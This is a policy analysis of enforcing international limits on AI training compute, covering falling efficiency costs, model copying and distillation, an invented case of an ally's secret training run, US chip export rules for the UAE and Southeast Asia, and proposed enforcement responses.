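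These methods answer part of Daley's objection, because they could keep the most valuable secrets, model weights and training data, away from inspectors. But a long series of answers may still reveal a pattern, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the results would hold against a government's intelligence service. He proposes that the two sides test equipment together before negotiating, as scientists did for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban, though joint testing for AI would have to move much faster.

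Limited disclosure also depends on who receives the information. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from taking data out of a training site and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive ones. But it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, without filtering. Scher and colleagues include this rule because neither government would trust an international body to decide what it should see. A company in another member country, such as Britain or South Korea, that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code to inspectors from both Washington and Beijing. Its government might well prefer to stay outside the agreement, or to ask Washington or Beijing for an exception.

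## How falling costs wear down limits on AI

A limit on training compute works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the limit allows. How long that remains true depends on four things, all of which are falling: the difficulty of learning how to build such a model, the amount of computation needed, the price of that computation, and the difficulty of copying the model once someone has built it. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons also spread, yet few states have built them, because lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle.

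### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, paid a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. Officials called the next state to get the bomb the "Nth country". The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a bomb for such a state, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

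Two physicists with new doctorates began the work, and a third joined in 1965. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that facial expressions wouldn't give anything away. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which was harder to design than the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, partly because they found it more interesting. One of them, David Dobson, recalled that a senior weapons designer later told him the bomb would have made a bang "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" (National Security Archive, 2025).

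The experiment is weaker evidence than people often assume. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that censors removed almost everything about whether the design would have worked. In the text that remains, the laboratory's calculations differ from the designers' figures, and its reviewers call confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The designers were also unusually able, and the laboratory estimated that they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

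Even with a perfect design, they would still have had no plutonium. The laboratory's report called making it "the major expense". Producing 50 kg would take 100 tons of uranium, several hundred staff, and a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants that would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Other governments can refuse to sell much of this, and satellites can detect a good deal of it.

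Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the success of nuclear monitoring to the difficulty of getting nuclear material and the visibility of the plants that process it. They worry that 3D printing and AI could reduce both by helping a state make centrifuge parts and by replacing some of its experts. Because they chose their model's starting values themselves, the model illustrates the danger but does not measure it.

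Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. But a bomb needs a certain minimum of plutonium, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by two-thirds each year, the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kg would have dropped to about 100 grams after four years, and inspectors at a large reprocessing plant would have no chance of noticing that such a small amount was missing.

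### How long a compute threshold lasts

Let C be the compute that a capability needs today, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years, the same capability needs:

C / g^t

It falls to a threshold T when:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, developers would need to cut the compute a hundredfold to reach it legally, and ten-thousandfold to get below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no report.

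In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts published estimates of g at 3 to 60. The table uses four values from that range. Its last column assumes chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of capacity. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 of these chips today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the capability costs 10^24 FLOP | Years until it costs 10^22 FLOP | Chips for a 90-day run after three years |
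|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 8.4 | 1,200 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 5.1 | 150 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1 |

The fastest rates come from about two years of data, and nobody has shown that they could last three more. But even at the slowest rate, a threshold that looks strict when governments sign an agreement would allow today's most expensive capabilities within about four years.

Computation is also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5x a year for six decades. Combined with an efficiency gain of 3x a year, this would cut the cost of a given capability by 4.5x a year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $1.1 million after three years. Cheaper chips weaken a FLOP threshold only indirectly. A run still needs the same number of operations, but more governments and companies can afford to exceed the threshold.

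### Why the estimates differ

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The study covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It therefore missed gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step.

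The 6x figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used the equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability improves with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6. But only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, were available for estimating k. Depending on which generation of Llama was used, the factor was 4, 5 or 20.

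Both of the fastest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft. For each of a series of capability levels, he found the model that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60x. His best guess was 20x, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2x and 200x.

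A few unusual models can distort this method's results. At one capability level, the estimated trend was about 30,000x a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level using an enormous amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later using far less. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Grok 3 and a large Llama model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that 3x was too low.

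The estimates also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how cheaply developers can match a capability that someone has already demonstrated. They know the goal is possible, and they can copy published methods and train on the leader's output. Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude the last advantage by leaving out models they knew had learned from stronger ones.

The catch-up rate is the right one for an agreement signed after someone has built a dangerous model. If an agreement were signed before anyone built one, and it held, a cheat would have no such model to copy. The slower rates would then be a better guide, and a threshold might last years longer than the 60x figure suggests.

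Newer estimates mostly fall between 2x and 10x. The International AI Safety Report gives 2x to 6x, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of 3x to 4x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a researcher who also worked on the 2024 study, offers a guess of 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. At 10x, the threshold in the example would last two years. The article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and reports a criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated.

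Progress also varies by ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that models could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked the estimate against later models. The estimate held up well on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best score kept rising. A threshold could therefore keep limiting some abilities long after it stops limiting others.

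### Copying a finished model

A violator may not need to train a model if someone else already has. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Copies are also very hard to eliminate. Developers spread a model across many chips during training and save versions of it as they go. If a government ordered a developer to delete a model, other governments could not reliably confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem and thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model would be much easier than containing it afterwards.

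The lag between a leading model and a comparable open-weight one can be short. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a similar model, R1, about four months later. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months in 2025, and thought the closest competitor outside both countries was probably a couple of years behind. Other countries would get a model six months behind the American lead only if the Chinese company published its weights, as DeepSeek does. The American or Chinese government could therefore lengthen the lag by persuading its own companies to stop publishing weights.

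Distillation shortens the time it takes for a capability to fall within a compute limit. A developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher, so the new model does not have to learn everything from raw data. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The same reduction would take a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP down to 3 × 10^24, and one more year of progress at 3x would bring it down to the MIRI draft's limit. Without distillation, reaching that limit would take more than four years at the same rate.

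DistilBERT was a small model for fairly simple language tasks, so frontier developers may not save as much compute. The 3 percent figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist, so a developer with no strong teacher gains little from it. A company can refuse to serve customers who might copy its model, and Anthropic reportedly stopped OpenAI's staff from using its model Claude. But nobody can cut off access to a teacher whose weights are already public.

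### What cheaper violations do to enforcement

As costs fall, more states become able to break an agreement. Suppose each capable state has a 2 percent chance of cheating in a given year. With five such states, the chance of at least one violation that year is about 10 percent. With fifty, it is about 64 percent, even though no government has become less trustworthy.

Each violator also needs less from its suppliers. South Korea could not build its reprocessing plant without foreign help. In AI, a government that needs 32,000 advanced chips has to place orders that the manufacturer and the exporting government will notice. If it needs only 150, it might take them from a university or buy them from a reseller, and intelligence agencies could easily miss either.

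Denial is particularly weak against strategic partners, because the enforcer has often sold them chips already. A supplier can refuse the next shipment, but the chips in the partner's data centres will keep working for years. They may even become more useful for breaking the agreement, since each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips train a more capable model. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

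The United States could still threaten a partner's trade, aid or military protection, because that leverage does not depend on the cost of AI. But these are the penalties that governments have been most reluctant to impose on partners, as Pakistan's case shows. They are also less likely to stop a program that the partner can hide in a small building and restart cheaply. This lowers p, the chance that punishment would work in the earlier inequality, so toleration looks more attractive even if a violation would do as much harm as before.

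### The case that size still matters

The best models still need vast resources, which is one reason to expect compute limits to keep working. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the training compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. On this evidence, a state that could do only small, secret training runs would fall further behind the leaders every year.

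The same data also show that older capabilities now require much less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

A violator that falls behind the leaders can still be dangerous, depending on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop one country from gaining a military advantage over another, a small training run that produces an outdated model may not matter much. But if the aim is to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon, a model that can give that help is dangerous however far ahead the leaders are, just as a nuclear bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. And if an agreement stopped the leaders from advancing, a violator would only have to reach a fixed level of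 capability to catch up.

A better argument for compute limits is that efficiency gains may depend on large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other advances follow this pattern, small runs gain less than average from progress, and a limit on compute would also slow the progress that could undermine it. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI draft's limit.

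*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise argues that capabilities could stall if compute stopped growing. It adds that researchers facing a permanent limit might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress came from companies that could keep buying more chips, so it may not predict what people would invent if compute were capped.

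### Ways to keep a limit effective

Governments could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let them change it after the agreement takes effect. If efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut the threshold from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^22 within roughly four years to keep up. The ban would then reach many ordinary researchers, and inspectors would have to find clusters too small to require registration under the draft.

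The members would also have to agree on each cut without knowing how fast efficiency was improving. Epoch AI's range runs from 2x to 50x a year, and the original threshold in the example would last 6.6 years at the lowest rate but only 1.2 years at the highest. Countries that wanted to keep training larger models could cite the lower rate, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. An automatic schedule would avoid repeated negotiations, but it could easily be too strict or too loose.

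Limits on publication and research would slow the efficiency gains. If they cut the rate from 6x a year to 2x, the threshold would last 6.6 years instead of 2.6. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. But the Livermore physicists drew on research into explosives, shock waves and reactors that scientists had published since 1945. Secrecy about bombs could not remove what people had learned for other reasons, and secrecy about AI would have the same weakness. Monitoring human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

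Controls on chips would make new methods harder to exploit but would not slow their discovery. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and restricting exports of chipmaking equipment so that production stays in a few places. He also suggests selling small buyers access to chips in large data centres instead of the chips themselves. That would preserve some leverage over partners, because an enforcer can suspend a cloud account more easily than it can recover a chip it has sold. Most computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, so these controls would work better now than after chips have spread.

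None of these measures would help much against a dangerous model that anyone could download. Barnett rates both the release of such a model and the spread of better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of chips as only difficult to reverse. Governments have more reason to act early on releases than on the exact threshold, because they can later lower a threshold that proves too high but cannot recall published weights.

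## Responding to a partner's violation of an AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no known binding international rule limits how powerful an AI model a country may train. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it does not ban such models. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, sets no limit on training either. No government has therefore had to decide whether to punish a partner for breaking such a limit. The closest evidence comes from US sales of advanced chips to partners, under export rules that the United States can tighten or relax on its own.

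### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council announced an "AI" dialogue. The White House gave no date for the channel to open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would have to tell the other.

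The talks have produced little since then. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). There is no known joint text. President Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would be broader if China understands it the same way. Neither commitment restricts training or comes with inspections.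 Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December.

Even the incident channel needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Both comments appear in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A working channel would let one government ask the other within hours about a suspicious training run, though neither has yet promised to answer.

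### What follows detection

In 1961, when arms control experts were arguing mainly about how to catch cheating, the American strategist Fred Iklé published *After Detection—What?* in Foreign Affairs. He argued that a government tempted to cheat cares less about whether others will notice than about how they will respond. If it expects only protests, good inspectors will not deter it. Iklé also warned that a violator could dispute the evidence and that democracies might be slow to accept the burdens of a response.

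The problem had already arisen in March 1935, when Germany announced that it was rebuilding its air force and army in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Detecting the breach required no inspectors, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, also far above the treaty's limits.

IAEA inspectors have goals for how much missing material they should be able to detect and how quickly. The quantity goal is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time goal is shorter for material that needs less work before it could go into a bomb: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so inspectors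 could meet the one-month goal and still be too late.

For AI, a compute threshold could serve as the quantity goal. The time goal would have to be shorter than the training run itself, with enough time left for governments to decide what to do and for their decision to take effect:

days to detect + days to decide + days to take effect < length of the run

### An invented case

In this invented example, an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and one of its signatories is a country that hosts American military bases. The country secretly trains a large model on 10,000 chips in a data centre it registered for ordinary commercial work. If the chips perform as in the earlier examples, the run will reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

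| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The run passes the legal limit |
| 45 | American intelligence discovers the run, which is half finished |
| 45–105 | The United States and its allies deliberate |
| 90 | The run ends, and the partner copies the model to several other sites |
| 105 | The allies agree to suspend chip sales |

Sixty days would be quick compared with nuclear cases. American officials argued for about six months over the Pervez arrest. The IAEA Board took more than four months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it noncompliant in 2005, and it took fifteen months to do so after another such finding in June 2025. The partner would probably say that it was training a weather model, or that its engineers had misread the rules. Allies would want to see the intelligence, and some would ask for an inspection first. These steps are all reasonable, but together they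 take longer than the 45 days that remain.

Stopping the run immediately on day 45 would still leave the partner with most of what it wanted, because it would already have a saved version trained with about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On the central estimates from Ho and Denain's team, halving the compute reduces a model's capability by about as much as five months of progress in algorithms and data would increase it. An interrupted model would be somewhat worse than this, because it would miss the adjustments developers usually make to the training settings towards the end of a run.

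Faster decisions alone cannot solve the problem either, because if the partner had 30,000 chips, it could finish the same run in 30 days, before anyone discovered it. It is better to act earlier, while the partner is ordering chips and building the data centre, which usually takes many months. In this case, though, the site was registered and the chips were lawful, so inspectors would have needed continuous monitoring to notice the change of use.

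By day 105, it is too late for a penalty to stop the partner from training the model. A penalty can still make the next model harder to train and leave the partner with fewer chips for running copies of this one. It can also discourage other countries from committing similar violations, which was the strongest reason for punishing a nuclear program that was unlikely to stop. The allies would have to accept a quarrel with the partner mostly to deter those other countries.

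### What an enforcer could withhold

Withholding new advanced chips, the obvious form of leverage, works slowly against a partner that already has plenty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions over 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. That is equivalent to about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, even if every fault destroyed a chip, a partner with no replacements would still have more than 90 percent of its cluster after a year. Denial would hurt more over several years, as the partner's chips fell further behind newer ones.

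Chipmaking equipment is harder to replace. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. But few partners make such chips, so a threat to withhold these machines would matter mainly to Taiwan and South Korea. The United States relies on both for chips, and a dispute with either could halt American AI projects before it stopped theirs.

Cloud services are faster to withdraw. An American company can suspend a customer's account in hours, and the customer has no chips of its own to use instead. Suspension works less well when the data centre is in the partner's territory, because the host government could order the operator to keep the machines running, or seize them. Washington's legal power over rented computing is also uncertain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, used to advise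 companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau also lobbied for a bill that would have given it that authority.

The United States could also cut off the partner's access to American AI models. This would be quick and would stop the partner from training its own model on the output of those models. But it would also hurt hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the violation, and many of them could switch to open-weight models from China.

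In the hypothetical case, only an American operator running the machines could have used any of these measures to stop the training in time. If a partner owns its chips, the threat has to deter it before the run begins. The partner must believe that Washington would carry out the threat, and recent chip sales are some evidence of whether it would.

### American chips in the Gulf

Export rules, not a treaty, govern American chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A buyer that sends the chips to China without permission breaks American law. But neither country has promised to limit its AI training, so training a very large model may not violate any law or agreement.

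Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Later approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. Microsoft said the same month that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 81,900 older A100 chips to the UAE. There is no complete public count of the chips that have arrived.

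Even one of these approvals is large compared with proposed AI limits. If a GB300 performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of capacity, 35,000 of them could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours. In 90 days they could complete 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is probably comparable to the largest training runs so far.

The department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish the details. American officials had worried for years about G42's ties to Chinese companies, which G42 said it had cut. The UAE also promised to match its AI projects at home with investment in American ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. That investment does not make the chips more secure, and the UAE could withhold it if Washington becomes too strict.

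In July 2026 Washington again relaxed its rules for the UAE, letting approved buyers get AI chips without a licence. These buyers include UAE government agencies, eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. State-owned corporations do not qualify as government agencies. Other Emirati companies can apply for approval, which depends partly on their compliance record, but the application process is still undefined, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*.

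The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, but its other reasons were unrelated to chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the department cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, as well as decades of cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Pakistan similarly got easier terms by helping in a regional war. The important difference is that Pakistan was breaking its promises at the time, and there is no public evidence that the UAE was.

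Saudi Arabia did not get this exemption, so its purchases still need licences. But the US-Saudi nuclear agreement shows that Washington is willing to relax other technology rules for the kingdom.

No diversion of the chips approved for G42 or Humain has become public, nor has any penalty against either company. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders would not necessarily know about a violation. An inspector counting chips in a data centre would notice if a thousand were missing, but could not tell from the count whether a customer was using the chips remotely on behalf of a Chinese company.

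### Stricter rules for other partners

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly targeted remote use of advanced chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

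Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre's operator will not say, the Bureau presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Most of the checking therefore falls to companies that profit from the sale.

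A "large amount" means more than about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running that many chips for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity could complete 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the licensing threshold and still exceed the MIRI draft's limit on training. The rule is meant to keep China behind, and a threshold chosen for that purpose would be too loose for a ban on dangerous models.

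The rule also imposes a licence requirement on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Singapore regularly hosts American warships. Washington will evidently inconvenience some partners to prevent diversion. It reduced the burden by exempting companies headquartered in the United States, if the exporter files reports. Israel is also at a disadvantage, because its chip designers cannot qualify for the easier treatment available to designers in many other allied countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

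The contrast between the UAE and the five new countries could reflect favouritism, since the UAE had just helped in a war. A more innocent explanation is that Chinese companies were known to be renting chips in Southeast Asia and investigators had a suspected smuggling case to pursue. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The UAE's exemption also covers only named buyers. As with South Korea and Iran in the 2000s, friendship and the facts of the case both favoured the same outcome, so one cannot tell from the outcome which mattered more.

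The Bureau treated past conduct leniently. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the Bureau advises companies that broke the rule to come forward. It now claims that much of the renting had been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its claims about earlier deals contestable. Either the Bureau tolerated widespread violations for three years, or it may be threatening companies for something that was legal.

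Under the rule, the Commerce Department will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These penalties are aimed at states, including friendly ones, but the department promises only to consider them. Zia ignored similarly vague warnings from Reagan.

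### Four proposed responses

Proposals for enforcing an AI agreement range from trade penalties to air strikes. The MIRI draft relies on joint action led by the United States and China. A milder approach is to withdraw access to chips, markets and services in steps. *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager) favours a nonproliferation system combined with norms on how states use the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival powers deter one another by threatening sabotage. The table gives a judgment of whom each proposal would restrain.

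| Response | A close ally of the United States | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Yes, while Washington and Beijing cooperate | Only while it consents | Only while it consents |
| Graduated loss of access | Yes, if it depends on American supplies | Hardly | Less as its own chips improve |
| Nonproliferation with norms of use | Yes, on possession as well as use | On use only, and weakly | On use only, and weakly |
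| Threatened sabotage | Doubtful | Possibly, by China | Possibly, by the United States |

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries, partly by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses. The coalition could impose economic sanctions on those that refused. Under the draft's enforcement articles, governments would normally first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If someone was still developing superintelligence, governments could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying data centres by force. The other parties would agree not to treat these actions as aggression.

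Under these articles, if an American ally ran the training in the hypothetical case, China could in principle bomb its data centre, and Washington would have promised in advance not to object. That might deter the ally very effectively, but it might also convince the ally that American protection was less reliable than before, which was the fear behind South Korea's nuclear program. Washington would probably try to stop such a strike regardless of what it had signed. Using force against the United States or China under the articles would mean war between nuclear powers, so in practice each would comply only as long as it wanted the agreement to survive.

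Smaller penalties may deter violations better because governments are more likely to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner would lose 100 from a complete cut-off but sees only a 10 percent chance of one. Its expected loss is 10. If a suspension would make it lose 30 and has an 80 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 24, so the lighter penalty deters more. An enforcer could begin by suspending new chip shipments within days of a credible report, then withdraw cloud services and model access if the partner refused inspection. The allies could agree that each step would take effect unless they voted to stop it, much as the Iran snapback allowed a veto to bring sanctions back rather than block them.

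Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would certify whether each country's regulation met agreed standards. Other states would refuse to sell AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to an uncertified country and would bar imports of products made with its AI. Because the body would judge governments rather than companies, a partner could not do what South Korea did in 2004 and blame a violation on a rogue laboratory. But governments would still have to carry out the penalties, and a certifier that depended on American money and expertise might hesitate to fail an American ally.

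Losing access would hurt China much less. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had placed few orders for it while it built up its own industry. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, American restrictions still slow China down, but China is already preparing to do without American chips, so withholding the H200 would do it little harm. The United States is vulnerable only to the allies that make its chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could badly damage the American AI industry if they acted together, but all four rely on American military protection.

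Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think that, among multilateral ways of governing powerful military technology, only nonproliferation combined with norms of use has a strong historical precedent. States that already have the technology keep it and stop it from spreading, but accept limits on how they use it. The NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and a norm against using them has held since 1945. The rule Bessent described, that humans must take part in major military decisions, would be a norm of use for AI.

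This bargain would restrict a close ally without frontier AI, and the United States would have an interest in keeping it restricted. The United States and China would give up almost nothing they already had, which makes the system easier to start but harder to defend as fair. It also does not address the danger MIRI worries about most, because the two countries most likely to build superintelligence could keep trying. Emery-Xu and his co-authors recognise that AI may spread too easily for such a system to be enough.

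Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that neither the United States nor China would let the other gain overwhelming power through AI, and that either could sabotage the other's training runs, first by covert hacking and, if necessary, by attacking power stations or data centres. Each side should therefore avoid trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

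Sabotage is the only one of these responses that could clearly have begun on day 45 of the invented case, because it needs no vote or agreement among allies. But it needs preparation, and its effects may not last. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Similarly, a developer whose training run fails can restart from the last saved version. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question whether threats of sabotage would be as reliable as the threat of nuclear retaliation.

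The scheme is poorly suited to violations by a partner. The United States would have to hack or bomb a data centre in a friendly country, possibly one full of American companies' equipment. It might do so covertly, but a secret attack would not show other states that the violation had been punished. China would be less reluctant to attack an American ally's data centre. If it attacked, the United States would have to decide whether to defend a partner that had broken the agreement.

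### Reasons to expect selective compliance

The sceptics' main argument applies to treaties in general. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argued that states usually keep their agreements because most agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. States have more to gain from cheating on a treaty that requires a real sacrifice, so such a treaty needs stronger enforcement to survive. On this view, Washington and Beijing would readily agree to exchange testing methods and would keep that promise, but they would be much less reliable about a limit that stopped their own companies from training the next model.

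Partners would have similar reasons to choose which rules to follow. A Gulf government that wants American chips will probably keep them out of China, because Washington watches that most closely. It has less reason to obey a limit on its own models if it thinks Washington would rather accept an AI-equipped partner than start a dispute. The enforcer would also find an AI violation easier to excuse than a nuclear one. A Pakistani bomb was clearly dangerous, but nobody can say with confidence that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is. An official who wanted to spare the partner could argue in good faith that the violation had done no harm.

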